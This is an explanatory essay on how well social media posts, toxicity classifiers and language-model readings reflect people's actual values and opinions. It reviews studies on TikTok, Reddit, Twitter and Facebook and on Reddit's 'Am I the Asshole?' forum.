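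Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. The researchers then asked about a break that all participating students at their university would take too. The average user would instead pay $24 for that break from TikTok and $6 for one from Instagram. Among people who kept using Instagram despite wishing it didn't exist, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason, compared with 40% of TikTok users in the same position.

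These students' preferences were consistent. They would rather be on the platform than be the only one off it, but many would rather nobody were on it. Their clicks can show only the first preference, because no individual user can choose the second. Similarly, Ruth may check the forum every day because her neighbours argue about the cycle lane there, but still wish they would settle it at a public meeting.

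College students are unusually heavy users, so the size of the effect probably differs for other people. It also depends on the question asked. When the researchers offered a shared four-week break, 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it.

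## What hostile posts show about their authors

A feed that promotes posts with many replies will show Ruth's "Cyclists are parasites" to a lot of people, who may decide that she is a hostile person. But she may have been in a bad mood and posting in a hostile thread, or the forum may bring out this sort of comment in almost anyone. Researchers have some evidence for each explanation, but much of it depends on software that classifies posts as hostile or not.

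### How software scores toxicity

Toxicity is the usual term for rude, hateful or abusive language. For most of the past decade, the standard tool for measuring it was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service scores text from 0 to 1, with separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. It will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

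*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the tool, argues that a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten readers would find the comment toxic, though people often read it that way. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and few forums are that toxic. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity when half of all comments are toxic, it multiplies the odds by nine. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, the same score raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:19, a 32% chance.

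Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, it labelled 49% fewer of them toxic.

Perspective scores text without the surrounding conversation, so it can't account for who is speaking or to whom. "Parasites" gets the same score whether Ruth is insulting cyclists or quoting what someone called her mother. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how a classifier that confuses using abusive words with mentioning them will flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. (Some writers also exploit the distinction by repeating an insult while claiming only to quote it.) Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective penalises slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and misses hatred that takes background knowledge to recognise. In Jigsaw's own early tests,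 the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

Dialect causes errors too. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. All five classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English. Some of this bias comes from the people who label the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes experiments in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect, and more likely to call African American English toxic if they held racist beliefs.

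Even careful annotators disagree about which comments are toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A toxicity score therefore predicts how some group of readers would react to a comment, which is quite different from what the writer felt or valued.

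### How many people write toxic posts

Americans greatly overestimate how many people write such posts. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,090 adults in three studies. Participants read how an earlier project had used Perspective to find severely toxic comments on Reddit over 18 months, then guessed what share of active accounts had posted at least one. The average guess was about 43%, but the project had found 3.1%.

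That figure depends heavily on the score threshold researchers choose. The project counted only comments that scored at least 0.9, and Lee and colleagues recalculated the figure for lower thresholds.

| Score needed to count as severely toxic | Accounts with at least one such comment |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% |
| 0.6 | 29.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.1% |

The guess was too high at every threshold, from about 13 times too high at the strictest to about a third too high at the loosest. Participants might have had a looser definition in mind, so the researchers asked 185 of them to sort 20 real comments, half of them severely toxic. They sorted the comments accurately, with no overall bias towards calling them toxic, but still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted severely toxic ones. All but eight guessed too high. This makes a misunderstanding of the definition less likely,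 but people tend to overestimate the size of any small group, so the error may have little to do with hostility in particular.

Participants were much better at judging volume. The 3.1% of accounts wrote 33% of all Reddit comments, toxic or not, and people in the first study guessed 38%. They seem to have noticed how much these accounts write but assumed that many more people were writing it, an easy mistake when participation is so unequal. But the project exaggerated the imbalance by counting an account as toxic after a single severely toxic comment. People who write constantly had far more chances to qualify, including through classifier error. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless comment in 10,000, someone who wrote 10,000 harmless comments would have a 63% chance of counting as toxic.

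In the third study, Lee and colleagues told some of the 611 participants the true figures and gave the others a short history of Reddit. Those who learned the figures felt better, saw less moral decline in the country, and were more likely to realise that other Americans also want less harmful content. Their general cynicism and trust in human nature did not change. The text with the figures also said that most people never share toxic content, so that reassurance may explain part of the benefit.

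### Whether angry posts come from angry people

Readers can also be wrong about how the writer of a hostile post feels. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady and colleagues ran three field studies on Twitter. They used software to find new tweets about contentious subjects, such as Amy Coney Barrett's Supreme Court confirmation and the 2020 election, and to classify them as outraged or not outraged. They then messaged the writers to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Participants answered within 15 minutes of posting, according to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think*.

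*People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (Dolan, 2023) reports on studies that included 333 writers. Later, 650 politically partisan observers each rated the emotions behind 30 tweets. The observers thought the writers were more outraged than the writers said they were. They did not overestimate happiness, so they weren't just reading strong emotion into everything. The error was larger among observers who spent more time on social media learning about politics. Brady suspects that these people see so much outrage from very active users that they come to expect it from everyone.

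Writers may put more anger into a tweet than they feel, or readers may see anger that isn't there. Brady told Dolan that the early data suggested exaggeration by writers could not be the whole explanation, but the study was not designed to separate the two. The angriest writers may also have ignored a stranger's message, and some who answered may have played down their anger. These uncertainties matter because outrage classifiers learn from human readers' labels, not from an independent measure of outrage. If readers overestimate outrage, the classifiers probably will too.

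The researchers also showed people invented newsfeeds. Those who saw feeds full of tweets whose outrage readers tend to overestimate thought the whole network was angrier, more extreme and more hostile to the other party, and they considered new outraged tweets more appropriate. In *Amplification of emotion on social media*, Goldenberg and Willer describe three stages at which emotion can grow: people express more than they feel, readers infer more than people expressed, and readers then overestimate the mood of the group.

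Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, published by the Institute for Replication, later found that a processing error had duplicated observations in the three field studies. All the reported effects remained after Carriere corrected it. The check used the original data, so it makes a calculation error unlikely but can't show whether other writers and observers would give the same result.

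Some of the anger is real. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* followed the same people over time and found that they reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they had been using Twitter. The study can't establish whether the Twitter use or the outrage came first, but it relied on people's own reports of their feelings, not on readers' guesses.

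### Hostile people or hostile threads

In eight studies with 8,434 people, Bor and Petersen (2021) found that people who were hostile in political discussions online were hostile offline as well, and that a drive for status set them apart. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, which uses surveys in more than one country and behavioural experiments, found little support for the popular theory that people who are civil in person lose their restraint online. Bor and Petersen suggest that the internet seems worse because hostile people are more visible there, where thousands can read an insult that only a few would hear at dinner, but they have only initial evidence for this explanation.

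Surveys on this subject rely on people admitting that they are hostile. *Social media users experience more political hostility*, a later cross-national study, checked whether people do so in a sample of 849 Americans. It used a virtual dice game that reduces the pressure to give respectable answers, and found no sign that people had been hiding their hostility.

Other researchers argue that almost anyone will behave badly in the wrong conditions. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, gave 667 Americans a quiz and then asked them to comment on an article about the 2016 Democratic primary. Some got an easy quiz. Others got one so hard that they averaged 1.9 correct answers out of 15, and then learned they had done worse than average. The first three comments under the article were either mild or hostile. Two raters who didn't know which group a comment came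 from decided whether it was trolling.

| Share of comments that were trolling | After the easy quiz | After the hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| First comments mild | 35% | 49% |
| First comments hostile | 47% | 68% |

A bad mood and a bad thread together nearly doubled the rate of trolling. The researchers assigned participants the quiz used to set their mood and the thread they saw, so personality can't explain the difference. But they defined trolling broadly enough to include sarcasm and off-topic remarks, which is why the rate was 35% even among people in a good mood in a civil thread. They counted one comment as trolling for predicting that Ted Cruz had a good chance of becoming president. Participants also had to comment, while many of them might normally have closed the page.

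Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16.5 million comments on CNN.com, where users could flag posts as abusive. A newcomer's post had a 2% chance of being flagged when none of the first four posts in an exchange had been, 7% when one had, and 49% when all four had. Users who had just received their first flag were also about twice as likely to get one in their next discussion as similar users who had never been flagged (4.6% against 2.1%).

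Cheng and colleagues then tried to predict which posts would be flagged. They scored each model by how often it rated a flagged post as riskier than an unflagged one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model given only the preceding posts scored 0.74, while one given only the writer's identity scored 0.66. They concluded that trolling depends more on the situation than on the person.

That comparison seems biased against the personality explanation. The sample had 116,026 posts by 45,895 users, or about two and a half posts each, which reveals very little about someone's habits. The researchers had also removed banned users, who probably included the most persistent trolls. They report that 26% of flagged posts came from people with no earlier flags, but every habitual troll has a first flagged post, so this figure overstates how much trolling comes from ordinary users.

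Both explanations can be right because Bor and Petersen compared people with each other, while Cheng and colleagues compared situations. The same few people could be the rudest in every thread while everyone gets ruder in a bad one. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) found something like this on Twitter during the 2020 US election year. Offline events drove all the major shifts in hostility. Users in the most hostile networks magnified those events, but divisive events also drew in people who weren't particularly disposed to hostility.

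### Hiding toxic posts from 742 people

Platforms affect how often their users see hostile threads, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when users see fewer. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, they recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random half of them, without telling them when the hiding started. The extension hid about 7% of what they would have seen, which reduced the average toxicity of the text they saw by 73%.

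The average toxicity of these users' own posts fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid those posts. This is the best evidence in this section that people's surroundings affect how hostile their writing is outside a laboratory. It doesn't prove that anyone became calmer, because people can't answer insults they don't see. The users may have been just as quick-tempered but provoked less often. The effect might have been larger if the extension had worked on phones, where participants spent roughly 40% of their Facebook and Twitter time.

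People who no longer saw toxic comments also used the platforms a little less. Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and they saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. Jigsaw defines toxic comments as those likely to make people leave a discussion, but these users spent less time on Facebook without them.

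Revealed preferences would suggest that users wanted the toxic posts back. The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing. The researchers also asked how much they would need to be paid to read more posts of the same kind. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but swearing made no difference. Apparently people will click on a hateful post out of curiosity and still prefer not to see another.

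### A person, a situation or a platform

A bad thread can weaken a toxic post as evidence about its writer, just as votes that reward hostility can. Suppose that ten of a hundred forum members are habitually hostile, and each member writes one post in a calm thread and one in a bad thread. (The rates are invented.)

| | Calm thread | Bad thread |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a habitually hostile member's post is toxic | 40% | 60% |
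| Chance that another member's post is toxic | 1% | 20% |
| Toxic posts expected | 4.9 | 24 |
| Share of them by habitually hostile members | 82% | 25% |

A toxic post in the calm thread is good evidence that its writer is habitually hostile, but one in the bad thread is more likely to come from someone who isn't. Habitually hostile people are ruder than others in both threads, as Bor and Petersen would expect, and nearly everyone behaves worse in the bad thread, as Cheng and colleagues would expect.

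A platform that makes bad threads more prominent will collect more posts like those in the right-hand column. The total will rise from 4.9 to 24 even if no member's character changes, so the amount of toxicity on a forum is better evidence about the forum than about its members' values. Differences between members in the same threads are better evidence of those values. To judge whether Ruth is hostile, an observer should look at what she writes when the thread is civil, and preferably at how she treats people offline.

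Even if Ruth were rude everywhere, that would show only that she has a habit of rudeness, not that she endorses it. The researchers in these studies didn't ask people who wrote toxic posts whether they would endorse those posts on reflection.

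## Whether values read from posts match values people report

The most direct way to check whether posts reflect their writers' values is to ask the writers. Ruth could fill in Schwartz's questionnaire, and a researcher could compare her answers with the values that a stranger or software finds in her comments. Researchers have made this comparison for individuals and for states and countries. The comparison works only if someone can tell which values a text expresses, and people often disagree about that.

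### Whether readers agree

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X. Each person scored 30 posts, from 0 to 6, on how strongly they expressed each of the nineteen values. Raters had some training first, and the researchers turned away anyone who did badly on a short test. For each post, they then compared how different raters had ranked the values.

| One rater's ranking compared with | Average correlation |
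|---|---|
| Another rater's | 0.20 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts that raters agreed about | 0.29 |
| The fine-tuned model, adjusted to that rater's habits | 0.33 |

These figures understate the agreement. Most posts express few values, so most scores are zero. If one rater sees only caring in a post and another sees only tolerance, their correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other seventeen values are absent. On the original scale, a typical rating was about 1.1 points from the average of the other raters. The fine-tuned model was 0.8 points away, so it predicted the average rating better than a typical rater did.

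But the typical reading may not be what the writer meant. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in other people's posts. A rater who worries about safety might see the same worry in Ruth's complaint about cyclists, while another might see only a wish to dominate.

The researchers didn't ask the people who wrote the posts, so a model trained on these ratings, like a toxicity classifier, learns to predict how readers interpret posts. If one model reads all of Ruth's posts, its habits of interpretation will affect every reading.

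### Essays and Facebook posts

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked people about their values as well as analysing their writing. They recruited 767 people through Amazon's site for small online jobs. Participants wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives and another six about what they had done in the past week, then completed a Schwartz questionnaire. The researchers used software to find words that tended to appear in the same essays. From these they defined 16 themes in the values essays, such as faith and honesty, and 27 in the behaviour essays, such as chores and pet care. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

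The essays matched the questionnaire on some values. For example, people who used more religious words scored higher on tradition. But the links were much weaker than the researchers expected from two measures of the same thing. They counted any correlation of 0.1 or more as a link, meaning that one measure explains at least 1% of the variation in the other. Even by that standard, using more words about work was not linked to higher achievement scores.

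Boyd and colleagues argue that people's own words are a better guide to behaviour than a questionnaire. Themes in the essays on values were linked to 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the questionnaire was linked to only 6. The essays had more chances to produce a link because they had 16 themes and the questionnaire had ten values, but luck would account for only two or three of the links. A more serious problem is that participants also described their behaviour in an essay. Someone who writes about family when asked about values will probably write about family again when asked about their week. However, participants also filled in a checklist of recent behaviour, and their answers closely matched their essays.

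The researchers then looked for the same 16 value themes in the Facebook status updates of 130,828 people. Only 1,260 of them had completed the questionnaire, and for them the links between words and answers were weaker than in the essays. The value themes were linked to many of the other subjects people posted about, and the questionnaire answers were again linked to few. But this time the value themes and the other subjects came from the same status updates. The researchers didn't let any word count towards both, but someone who posts about church will probably use both "God" and "worship", even if one word counts towards a value theme and the other towards another subject. The Facebook result therefore shows that people write consistently, but it doesn't show that they act on what they write.

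One essay shows how crude word counts can be. Boyd and colleagues present "Participant Z" as someone whose questionnaire reveals no particularly strong values but whose essay does, although the questionnaire score for power (−1.72, well below this person's average) seems informative. The essay scored more than four times the average for words about work, but it is only 84 words long, so that score represents four words. Two of them appear to be "best", once in the phrase "hoping for the best". A modern language model is unlikely to mistake that phrase for evidence of a work ethic, but it can still misjudge how much a person cares about what they mention.

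### Facebook posts by 125 students

Silva, Lo and Lim (2020), in *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*, had much more text from each person. They recruited 125 undergraduates in Singapore, who completed a Schwartz questionnaire and shared 383,335 Facebook posts, about 3,000 each. The researchers grouped the values into five broad types, split the students into higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves for each type, and tried to predict which half each student belonged to.

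Their table gives the chance that a model would rank a student from the higher half above one from the lower half, so guessing would again score 0.5. They didn't report correlations.

| Type of value | IBM's commercial tool, posts only | All standard word categories, posts only | 15 selected word categories, posts only | Full model, posts and profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
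| Hedonism | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Openness to change | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The last two columns use a dictionary that the researchers expanded to include Singlish, a local form of English that borrows from Chinese dialects, Malay and other languages. A student who calls an exam "chim" means it is difficult, which a standard dictionary would miss. The full model also uses the interests and groups listed on students' profiles, and accounts for how some values tend to go together and others to conflict.

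These are the most encouraging results for individuals, but they are probably too high. Silva and colleagues tried different numbers of word categories and kept the number that worked best on the same 125 students. With so few people, some of the selected categories probably fit this group by chance. The researchers later applied the model to 85,308 Twitter users in Singapore but had no questionnaires from those users to check it against.

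The students had also removed sensitive posts, which may be where public and private values differ most. Some of the remaining posts were from 2007, when many of the students must have been children. The researchers considered this acceptable because values are fairly stable. IBM's tool did little better than guessing, and worse than guessing for two of the five types, so a company can't assume a method that works for one community will work for another.

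### Casual chats with a chatbot

Language models can use the meaning of a whole conversation instead of counting words. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people in their twenties to chat with a friendly chatbot called Day over several weeks. Day's instructions didn't mention values. People sent it an average of about 159 messages each and talked about work, friends, games and dinner. A language model then read each person's messages and answered the 57 questions of a Schwartz questionnaire as it predicted that person would.

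The model's value scores correlated at about 0.58 with people's own scores. Its answers matched people's exactly 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. The 64% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because two sets of random answers would come within one point of each other 44% of the time.

Some of the agreement also comes from people giving similar answers. For freedom of thought, the model's ratings were within one point of people's own 75% of the time. But a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance was only 0.01, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model seems to have predicted roughly how people like these answer, but not which of them cared more about thinking for themselves. By the same statistic, it did better on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

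The model often rated a value as unimportant to participants who had not mentioned it. One participant gave national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. The model also put too much weight on small details. It inferred that another participant cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

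The researchers then showed participants two charts of their values without saying which came from the questionnaire and which from the chats. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart based on their questionnaire answers, and five preferred the model's. Even participants who admired the model's work pointed out that it had seen only part of their lives. One said that if she kept talking about her job, the model's impression of her would come from her job.

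Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, measured how much the values read from people's chats depend on whom they are talking to. Eighteen people supplied 79 private chat logs with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. A language model scored each conversation for Schwartz's ten values. Using only these scores, the researchers could match a new conversation to the right person or group 37% of the time, compared with 23% by guessing.

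Before seeing any results, participants answered questions such as whether they showed more of a given value towards one friend than another. When they had an opinion, it matched the direction of the difference in the model's results 71% of the time. The researchers asked about the largest differences the model found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones may be lower. The subject of a conversation may also explain some of the differences, since people tend to talk about achievement with an academic adviser, for example.

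Koo and colleagues don't treat any of these profiles as the authentic one. If Ruth seems combative on the forum, tactful with a colleague and tender with her mother, all three records may be accurate. Her questionnaire would give one overall set of priorities, so at least some of the records would not match it even if she had been sincere throughout.

### States and countries

A method that is unreliable for individuals might still work for large groups, because many individual errors cancel out. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, applied this idea to more than nine million posts and comments from 11,616 Reddit forums. One classifier estimated whether each text concerned each of Schwartz's ten values, and another estimated whether the text was positive or negative about that value.

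Their main dataset left out posts and comments with fewer than ten words or fewer than ten upvotes. Ruth's insult would have been too short, but a longer one with 210 votes would have been included. Her early fair-minded comments would have been left out because they got only two or three votes each. The filter reduces low-quality text, but it also makes the results partly reflect what readers rewarded.

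The researchers checked the first classifier by asking three people to rank posts by relevance to a value. The three people's rankings correlated with each other at 0.63 on average, and the classifier's ranking correlated with their combined ranking at 0.51. Whether a post was for or against a value was harder to judge, and two people agreed only moderately, although they settled their differences after discussion.

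US states whose forums discussed tradition more tended to be more religious in a Pew Research Center survey, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation with how conservative a state was is 0.55. Both figures use only the first classifier, which detects whether people are discussing tradition, not whether they approve of it. The forums for atheism and for religion both scored high on tradition, and both had a negative attitude towards it. People in a religious state might mention tradition often because they like it or because they are tired of hearing about it.

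The researchers directly compared countries' values on Reddit with their Schwartz questionnaire results. They found 32 countries with enough posts in the national language, took up to 2,000 posts and 2,000 comments from each, and translated them into English. For each value, they checked whether countries that ranked high on Reddit also ranked high in the questionnaires. The average correlation across the ten values was −0.03, so there was no overall relationship. Some values may have correlated positively and others negatively, but a researcher would need to know which before relying on the method.

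The two results are compatible. The comparison of states involved one country, mostly one language, and a single value with an obvious connection to religion. It also used surveys of religion and politics, not of Schwartz values. The comparison of countries was a much harder test, and translation may have removed some of the differences between countries. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that Reddit users differ from the people who answer surveys, and that people online tend to react to things more than survey respondents do. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use online behaviour as a direct substitute for surveys.

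### Opinions in tweets and surveys

Basic values are abstract, so opinions on specific topics might be a fairer test. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, studied opinions on Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines. They used a large American survey, run repeatedly from April 2020, in which respondents could share their Twitter names. Five of the researchers read 1,372 tweets by 1,129 respondents and judged whether each writer was for, against or neutral. They then compared these judgments with the same people's survey answers.

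The tweets were good evidence of some opinions. When the readers thought that someone supported Trump or opposed masks, vaccines or lockdowns, their judgment matched the person's survey answer more than 90% of the time, excluding neutral answers. The opposite judgments were less reliable. About 30% of the people who seemed to support masks or vaccines had opposed them in the survey, and about 25% of those who seemed to oppose Trump had said they had voted or would vote for him.

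Those error rates would probably be lower on a real platform. The researchers chose similar numbers of people on each side, but in the survey, mask supporters outnumbered opponents by more than four to one. If the readers made mistakes at the same rates in a sample with that ratio, only about 9% of the people they judged to support masks would in fact have opposed them.

The readers' biggest failure was that they almost never identified people with neutral views from their tweets. In the survey, 44% of respondents were neutral on vaccines and 37% were neutral on lockdowns. Undecided people may have tweeted only once they had made up their minds, or they may have avoided expressing doubts in public. Anyone who relied on the tweets would have counted far fewer undecided people than the survey did.

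Some people had changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, including some who had resisted vaccines and later got one. Joseph and colleagues compared people's answers in different rounds of the survey to check whether this could explain all the mismatches. Whatever the gap in time, a person's answers in two rounds matched each other more often than a survey answer matched a tweet, so changes of mind were only part of the explanation.

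Tweets about lockdowns were especially hard to interpret. Parents complained that teaching their children at home was exhausting, but many also thought lockdowns were necessary. A reader could easily mistake a complaint about a policy's effects for opposition to the policy. Ruth's comments raise the same problem, because she might hate losing the spaces outside the pharmacy and still think the town needs a cycle lane.

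### Questionnaires as a yardstick

Researchers still use questionnaires as the standard for judging other measures. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), for example, takes its value profiles from 959 Americans who answered the same 57 questions that Yun and colleagues used. But questionnaires record stated preferences, which can also be wrong.

People sometimes answer questionnaires in ways that flatter themselves. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study thought that errors in his questionnaire came from wanting to feel better about himself, while errors in the values read from his chats came from missing information. Another participant rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2. She thought the lower score had some merit, since she cared about nature but did little to protect it. That score could still be wrong, because people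 can sincerely value things they neglect.

Participants also misread questions or brought their own associations to them. One hesitated to say she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because she thought it might make her sound like a Republican. A Korean participant said people from her country tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale. Researchers usually subtract each person's average score from their ratings, which corrects for people who rate everything highly. It doesn't fully correct for people who avoid both ends of the scale, because the differences between their values still look smaller than they are.

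A questionnaire's fixed categories can also miss the specific things people value. Boyd and colleagues point out that someone asked to describe her values might say that she wants to be a good mother. Schwartz's questionnaire scores related values, such as benevolence, but not that one. Similarly, it could record that Ruth values caring, but not that for her this means getting her mother to the pharmacy. Her posts might express that value better than her score does, so a weak match between them wouldn't show that the posts were wrong.

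Unreliable questionnaires can explain only part of the gap, though. Researchers measure how consistently people answer several questions about the same value on a scale where 1 is perfect. The highest correlation that even a perfect reading of someone's posts could be expected to have with their questionnaire is roughly the square root of that figure. For Silva and colleagues' students, consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, which would allow correlations of about 0.85 to 0.93. The links that Boyd and colleagues found were far weaker. Some narrower values are much harder to measure. Among Yun and colleagues' participants, consistency for freedom of thought was only 0.18, which would limit the correlation to about 0.42. (With 20 people, that estimate is itself very rough.)

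The people in Joseph and colleagues' study answered consistently from one survey to the next, but their answers could still have been wrong, because they could have given the same respectable answer each time. Joseph and colleagues conclude that neither surveys nor tweets are the best measure of opinion. That seems right as a general rule, although the survey was clearly more informative about undecided people, who barely showed up in the tweets.

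### What a better test would need

Researchers could test this better by surveying people first and collecting their posts afterwards, as Oswald and her co-authors recommend. But people can refuse to share their posts, and only 14% of respondents in Joseph and colleagues' survey gave a Twitter name. So researchers would need to compare the questionnaire answers of people who shared their posts with those of people who didn't.

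Researchers should ask people about the same things they post about. If Ruth writes about a cycle lane, they should ask her about the lane, the parking spaces and how people ought to treat each other in an argument, as well as about caring and security in general. They should ask privately, close to the time she posts, and again a few weeks later. If her two sets of answers disagree, researchers shouldn't expect her posts to match both.

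Researchers should also ask Ruth what she meant, for example by having her rate the values in some of her own posts before strangers and a language model rate them. If the strangers disagree with her, they may have misread her. If they agree with her about the posts but her questionnaire answers differ from those ratings, it is more likely that she writes differently from how she answers questions, or that the questionnaire missed something.

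The posts should come from several settings, and the model must have the option of reporting no evidence for a value. Koo and colleagues added this option after early trials in which models without it gave low scores to values that people hadn't discussed. The same option might have prevented the mistake about national security in Yun and colleagues' study.

The researchers should then check whether the model has learned anything specific to Ruth. They could compare its predictions with a profile of the average person, or swap profiles between participants, as Park did with news readers' lists of interests. If Ruth's answers fit a stranger's profile almost as well as her own, the model has mostly learned what people have in common.

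None of this would establish which values Ruth would endorse after reflection. Researchers could ask her which of her old comments she would post again, and also show her where those comments differ from her questionnaire answers. They should hold back the model's explanations until she has answered, since the participant who doubted his concern for national security did so only after reading a persuasive account of why he didn't care. She might decide that her questionnaire answers were too polite, that her posts were too harsh, or that neither showed what she cares about.

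## Forums where people judge right and wrong

When Ruth called cyclists parasites, she was arguing about parking, so an observer can only guess which values lay behind the insult. On some forums, people ask about right and wrong directly. Suppose Ruth asks on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum, whether she was wrong to insult cyclists after one of them clipped her mother's walking frame. Strangers will judge her behaviour, and most will explain why. If people express considered values anywhere in online conversation, they should do so there.

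### How the forum reaches a verdict

The forum has 24 million members, according to Nautilus, and its moderators call it "a catharsis for the frustrated moral philosopher in all of us". Each post describes a conflict in the poster's own life. Anyone who replies directly to the post must give a verdict, as *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) explains, and commenters usually add their reasons. They use a set of labels, which *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) defines as follows.

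| Label | Short for | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other person |
| YTA | You're the asshole | The poster |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Both |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody |
| INFO | Not enough info | Unclear until the poster adds details |

Readers then vote the comments up or down, and the verdict in the highest-scoring comment becomes the official one. Commenters nearly always pick a side. NTA and YTA made up 98.6% of the verdicts on 22,451 posts from late 2024, according to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025).

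These comments should be closer to considered values than most online text, because they answer a question about what someone ought to have done. Commenters' reasons also help show which values lie behind their verdicts. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reproduces a post by a woman who had refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her sister, whose social anxiety made it hard to ask the staff. The writer of the top comment blamed her, reasoning that a coffee order would be a good occasion to make the sister face her fears, but that an unwanted pregnancy was too much to risk. A bare vote against the poster might have been read as disapproval of pushing anxious people, but the comment shows that its writer accepted doing so when less was at stake.

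But people who give a reason for their judgment may not have reflected on it. They can decide in a second and find the reason afterwards, and they lose nothing by judging a stranger. The same top comment accused the poster of a "cruel power play", wording that may partly reflect what gets votes.

### What distorts the verdicts

Commenters hear only the poster's side. In the 10,826 posts that Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied, Redditors cleared the poster in 76% and put the sole blame on the poster in 17%. Most people who ask whether they did wrong may be worriers who didn't, but their one-sided accounts may also sway the verdicts. Ruth, for example, would probably mention the pharmacy and the walking frame in her story, and a cyclist who had read her insult might point out that he had never been near her mother.

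Some stories may be invented, and commenters have no reliable way to check. Readers who believe a false story can still judge it sincerely, so invented stories distort the verdicts less than they distort estimates of which dilemmas people actually face. A writer who wants votes can also arrange the facts so that one answer is obvious.

The people judging are also unrepresentative. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, cite an estimate that 44% of Reddit's users are aged 18 to 29. They limit their conclusions to the United States and suggest that people in societies that put more weight on family duty and group harmony might judge the same conflicts differently.

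Finally, commenters can see what others have already decided. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) write in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* that votes on the forum tend to gather around the leading verdict. To test how much a crowd's opinion matters, they gave 2,159 people two dilemmas each from the forum. Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of the forum's commenters had agreed with them, while a control group saw no one else's opinions. Everyone then answered again.

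After people saw how the verdicts were split, without reading any arguments, 15.9% of their answers had a different verdict or less confidence, compared with 5.3% in the control group. The figure was 27.3% when people learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% when they were in the majority. Seeing the split also made some people more confident. Confidence rose in 25.9% of the answers where it could rise, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

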